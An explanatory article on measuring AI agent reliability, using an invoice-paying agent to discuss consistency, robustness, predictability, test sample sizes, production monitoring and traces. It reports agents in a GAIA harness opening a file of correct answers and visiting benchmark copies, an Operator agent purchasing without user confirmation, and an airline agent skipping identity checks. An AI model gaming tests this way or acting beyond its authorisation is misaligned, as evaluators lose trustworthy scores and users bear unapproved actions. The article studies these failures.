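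Recent models broke far fewer rules than earlier ones. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is also the costliest kind for an invoice agent. GPT-5.5 still broke a rule in 6.4% of τ-bench tasks. Its harm score of 0.40 corresponds to an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1.

### When a weak agent scores well

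An agent that fails every task has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. If it also states 0% confidence each time, its predictability is perfect too. This happens to some extent in the real data. The least accurate agent on GAIA solved 12.9% of the tasks and tied for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84, with agents that solved 68.5%, 73.3% and 79.2%.

A ratio to the agent's own baseline can also make a weak agent look robust. An agent that falls from 10% to 9% under faults scores 0.9, the same as one that falls from 80% to 72%. On GAIA, an agent with 34.4% accuracy scored 1.00 on all three measures of robustness.

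Rabanser and colleagues intend this separation, since they want to report reliability alongside accuracy. But the separation is incomplete, because their predictability score is based on the Brier score, which depends heavily on accuracy. For example, an agent that always states 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy.

A simple way to judge an agent's stated confidence is to compare its score with the score from stating the agent's average accuracy, a, for every task. That baseline scores 1 − a(1 − a). The table makes this comparison for three agents on τ-bench, using Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

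| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Predictability from always stating the average accuracy | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.5's stated confidence predicted its success about as well as stating 79.5% for every task would have. The other two models' confidence was a worse predictor than stating their average accuracy every time. Claude 3 Haiku was slightly more robust than GPT-5.5, although it failed four tasks in five. With 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy, so small differences in the table mean little.

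### Did reliability rise much less than accuracy?

The paper's main conclusion is that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. In the dashboard's averages over both tests, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

These ranges exaggerate the difference because accuracy and reliability started at different levels. The least accurate agent already had a reliability of 0.69, so no agent could exceed it by more than 0.31. A fairer comparison is how much of the distance to a perfect score the better agents covered. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 covered 74% of the distance from Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy to 100%, and a little over 60% of the distance in reliability. On GAIA, the most accurate agent covered 76% of the distance in accuracy and 48% in reliability. Reliability still lagged by this measure, but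 by much less than in the raw figures.

The breakdown of the improvement supports the paper's concern better than its overall size does. More than four fifths of the gain from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 came from predictability, which rises to some extent automatically as accuracy rises. Consistency rose by only 0.10, and robustness did not rise.

In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues concede that progress on reliability, though slower, may not be slow. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They do not expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that reliability might stop mattering if accuracy became high enough, which for high-stakes autonomous work they put at 99.9% to 99.999%.

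The conclusion may not hold for the newest models. The latest models on the dashboard are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May 2026, and Princeton notes that the dashboard still lacks Claude Opus 4.8. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Each test also used only one harness, and a different one could change the results.

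### How many runs a claim needs

If an agent fails with probability q on each task, the chance that n independent tasks all succeed is (1 − q)^n. After n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the q for which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

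| Claimed success rate | Tasks needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

If one task fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the owner needs roughly 4,700 tasks to support a claim of 99.9%. The test is also hard to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 tasks without a failure, and an agent with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

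A benchmark with a few hundred tasks cannot support such a claim even if the agent completes every task correctly. A perfect score on GAIA's 165 tasks would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.8%, and a perfect score on the 26 airline tasks would be compatible with a rate of up to 10.9%.

The formula needs separate invoices drawn at random from the agent's real work, so repeating the same tasks does not solve the problem. Agent A fails on every handwritten invoice, yet an owner could collect 3,016 clean runs from it by running 26 typed invoices 116 times each. Those repeats measure how consistent the agent is on those 26 invoices. If one invoice in 1,000 has an unusual layout that always defeats the agent, a sample of 165 will miss that layout 85% of the time.

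Errors in the benchmark also limit how much reliability it can measure. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect agent will appear to fail 1% of the time, however many runs are made. Nearly half of the original airline tasks were defective.

Comparing two versions of an agent can take as many tasks as proving a high success rate. An owner would need about 3,200 invoices for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 90% to 92%, at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same invoices can reduce this number.

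The most demanding reliability targets are too strict to verify by direct testing. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers in such fields also analyse how individual parts fail and what each failure would cause. Similarly, the owner of an invoice agent can show that ordinary code blocks any payment that differs from the purchase order, however often the model is wrong.

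### What deployed agents reveal

An agent in use handles far more tasks than a benchmark contains, and these are the tasks its owner cares about. But nobody has marked the right answers in advance, so the usual records give a much more accurate count of faults that raise an error than of faults that silently produce a wrong result.

Suppose the invoice agent handles 10,000 invoices a month and its logs contain an error message for 200 of them, an error rate of 2%. Retries may have fixed some of those errors, and the other 9,800 invoices may include wrong payments that look like successes. A clerk checks a random sample of 300 of those 9,800 and finds three wrong payments. The best estimate of the silent failure rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 20 to 280 wrong payments a month.

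The sample has to be random. Counting complaints instead would be misleading, because suppliers usually complain when they are underpaid but may not when they are overpaid. Staff corrections can also hide failures. If clerks catch four out of five wrong decisions before payment, the ledger shows only a fifth of the agent's mistakes, and the owner might conclude that the clerks are unnecessary.

A random sample is also likely to miss rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a review from September 2026, describes agent failures as often heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. If one of the 10,000 payments is a $100,000 mistake, a check of 300 invoices has a 3% chance of including it. The owner would do better to check every payment above a certain amount and sample the rest. For systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, the review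 also adds recoverability and governability to the four dimensions described above.

Public incidents show that a failure can happen but not how often it does, because we don't know how many conversations the systems handled correctly. Rabanser and colleagues describe an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. They also mention OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

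Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have revealed the weaknesses of Operator, the New York chatbot and the Replit agent before release. This is plausible, but they matched the metrics to failures that had already happened and did not test the systems. Testing can reveal a problem such as unauthorised purchases only if somebody thinks to test for it.

Low failure rates in use may also reflect how people use an agent more than how good it is. Owners tend to give an agent the work they expect it to do well and keep a person in charge of the rest. An agent that is reliable on typed invoices from 20 regular suppliers may become less reliable when the company adds 200 new suppliers.

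Even without such a decision, conditions change. A supplier redesigns its invoices, the company amends its policy, or the model's provider releases an update. Speakers at a webinar reported in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) warned about silent failures, semantic drift and embedding drift. Semantic drift is a gradual change in the meaning of what a system reads or writes, and embedding drift is a gradual change in the numbers a retrieval module uses to represent the meaning of text. The speakers discussed continuous evaluation as a response. The invoice agent's owner could keep a set of checked invoices, test the agent on them after every update, and regularly add new ones to keep the set similar to current work.

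### Tracing a failure to its source

A failure rate does not show which module to repair. For that, the owner needs a trace, a record of every step in one task, with each module's inputs and outputs. A useful trace also includes times, error messages, retries, and the versions of the model, the prompt and any documents. For the invoice with the misread total, it might contain:

| Module | Input | Output |
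|---|---|---|
| Perception | The scan | 40 chairs at $120, total $4,900 |
| Retrieval | The order number | An order for $4,800 and a delivery allowance of 3% |
| Reasoning | The record, the order and the policy | Pay $4,900, within the allowance |
| Action | The decision | The bank's confirmation of $4,900 |

To locate the fault, an investigator looks for the earliest wrong output that came from correct input. In this case, it is the total from the perception module. A log containing only the decision and the confirmation would have shown nothing unusual.

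The investigator can test this diagnosis by rerunning the later steps several times with a simulated bank, both with and without correcting the total to $4,800. If the agent pays $4,800 with the correction but not without it, the misreading was probably the cause.

Traces from many audited invoices also give each module's error rate. If perception misreads 20 of 1,000 invoices and retrieval returns the wrong order for 49 of the remaining 980, the error rates to use in the product rule are 2% for perception and 5% for retrieval.

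A trace can also reveal that an apparent success should not count as one. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline agent changes the right customer's booking without verifying the caller's identity.

The researchers found similar problems in their own GAIA tests. An audit of the harness showed that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that many had gone straight to websites with copies of the benchmark. Every task with an Excel spreadsheet had also failed because a software component was missing. The first two problems could raise the scores and the third lowered them, but a reader could not have seen this from the final percentages. The published results come from a corrected harness.

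Traces contain bank details and other confidential data, so the owner has to restrict access and decide how long to keep them. Many systems could save space by storing only a random sample, but if the software keeps one trace in 100, a supplier's complaint will almost always concern an invoice whose trace was not kept. Keeping every trace that contains an error message does not help with silent faults. For payments, the owner could keep every trace until the dispute period ends.
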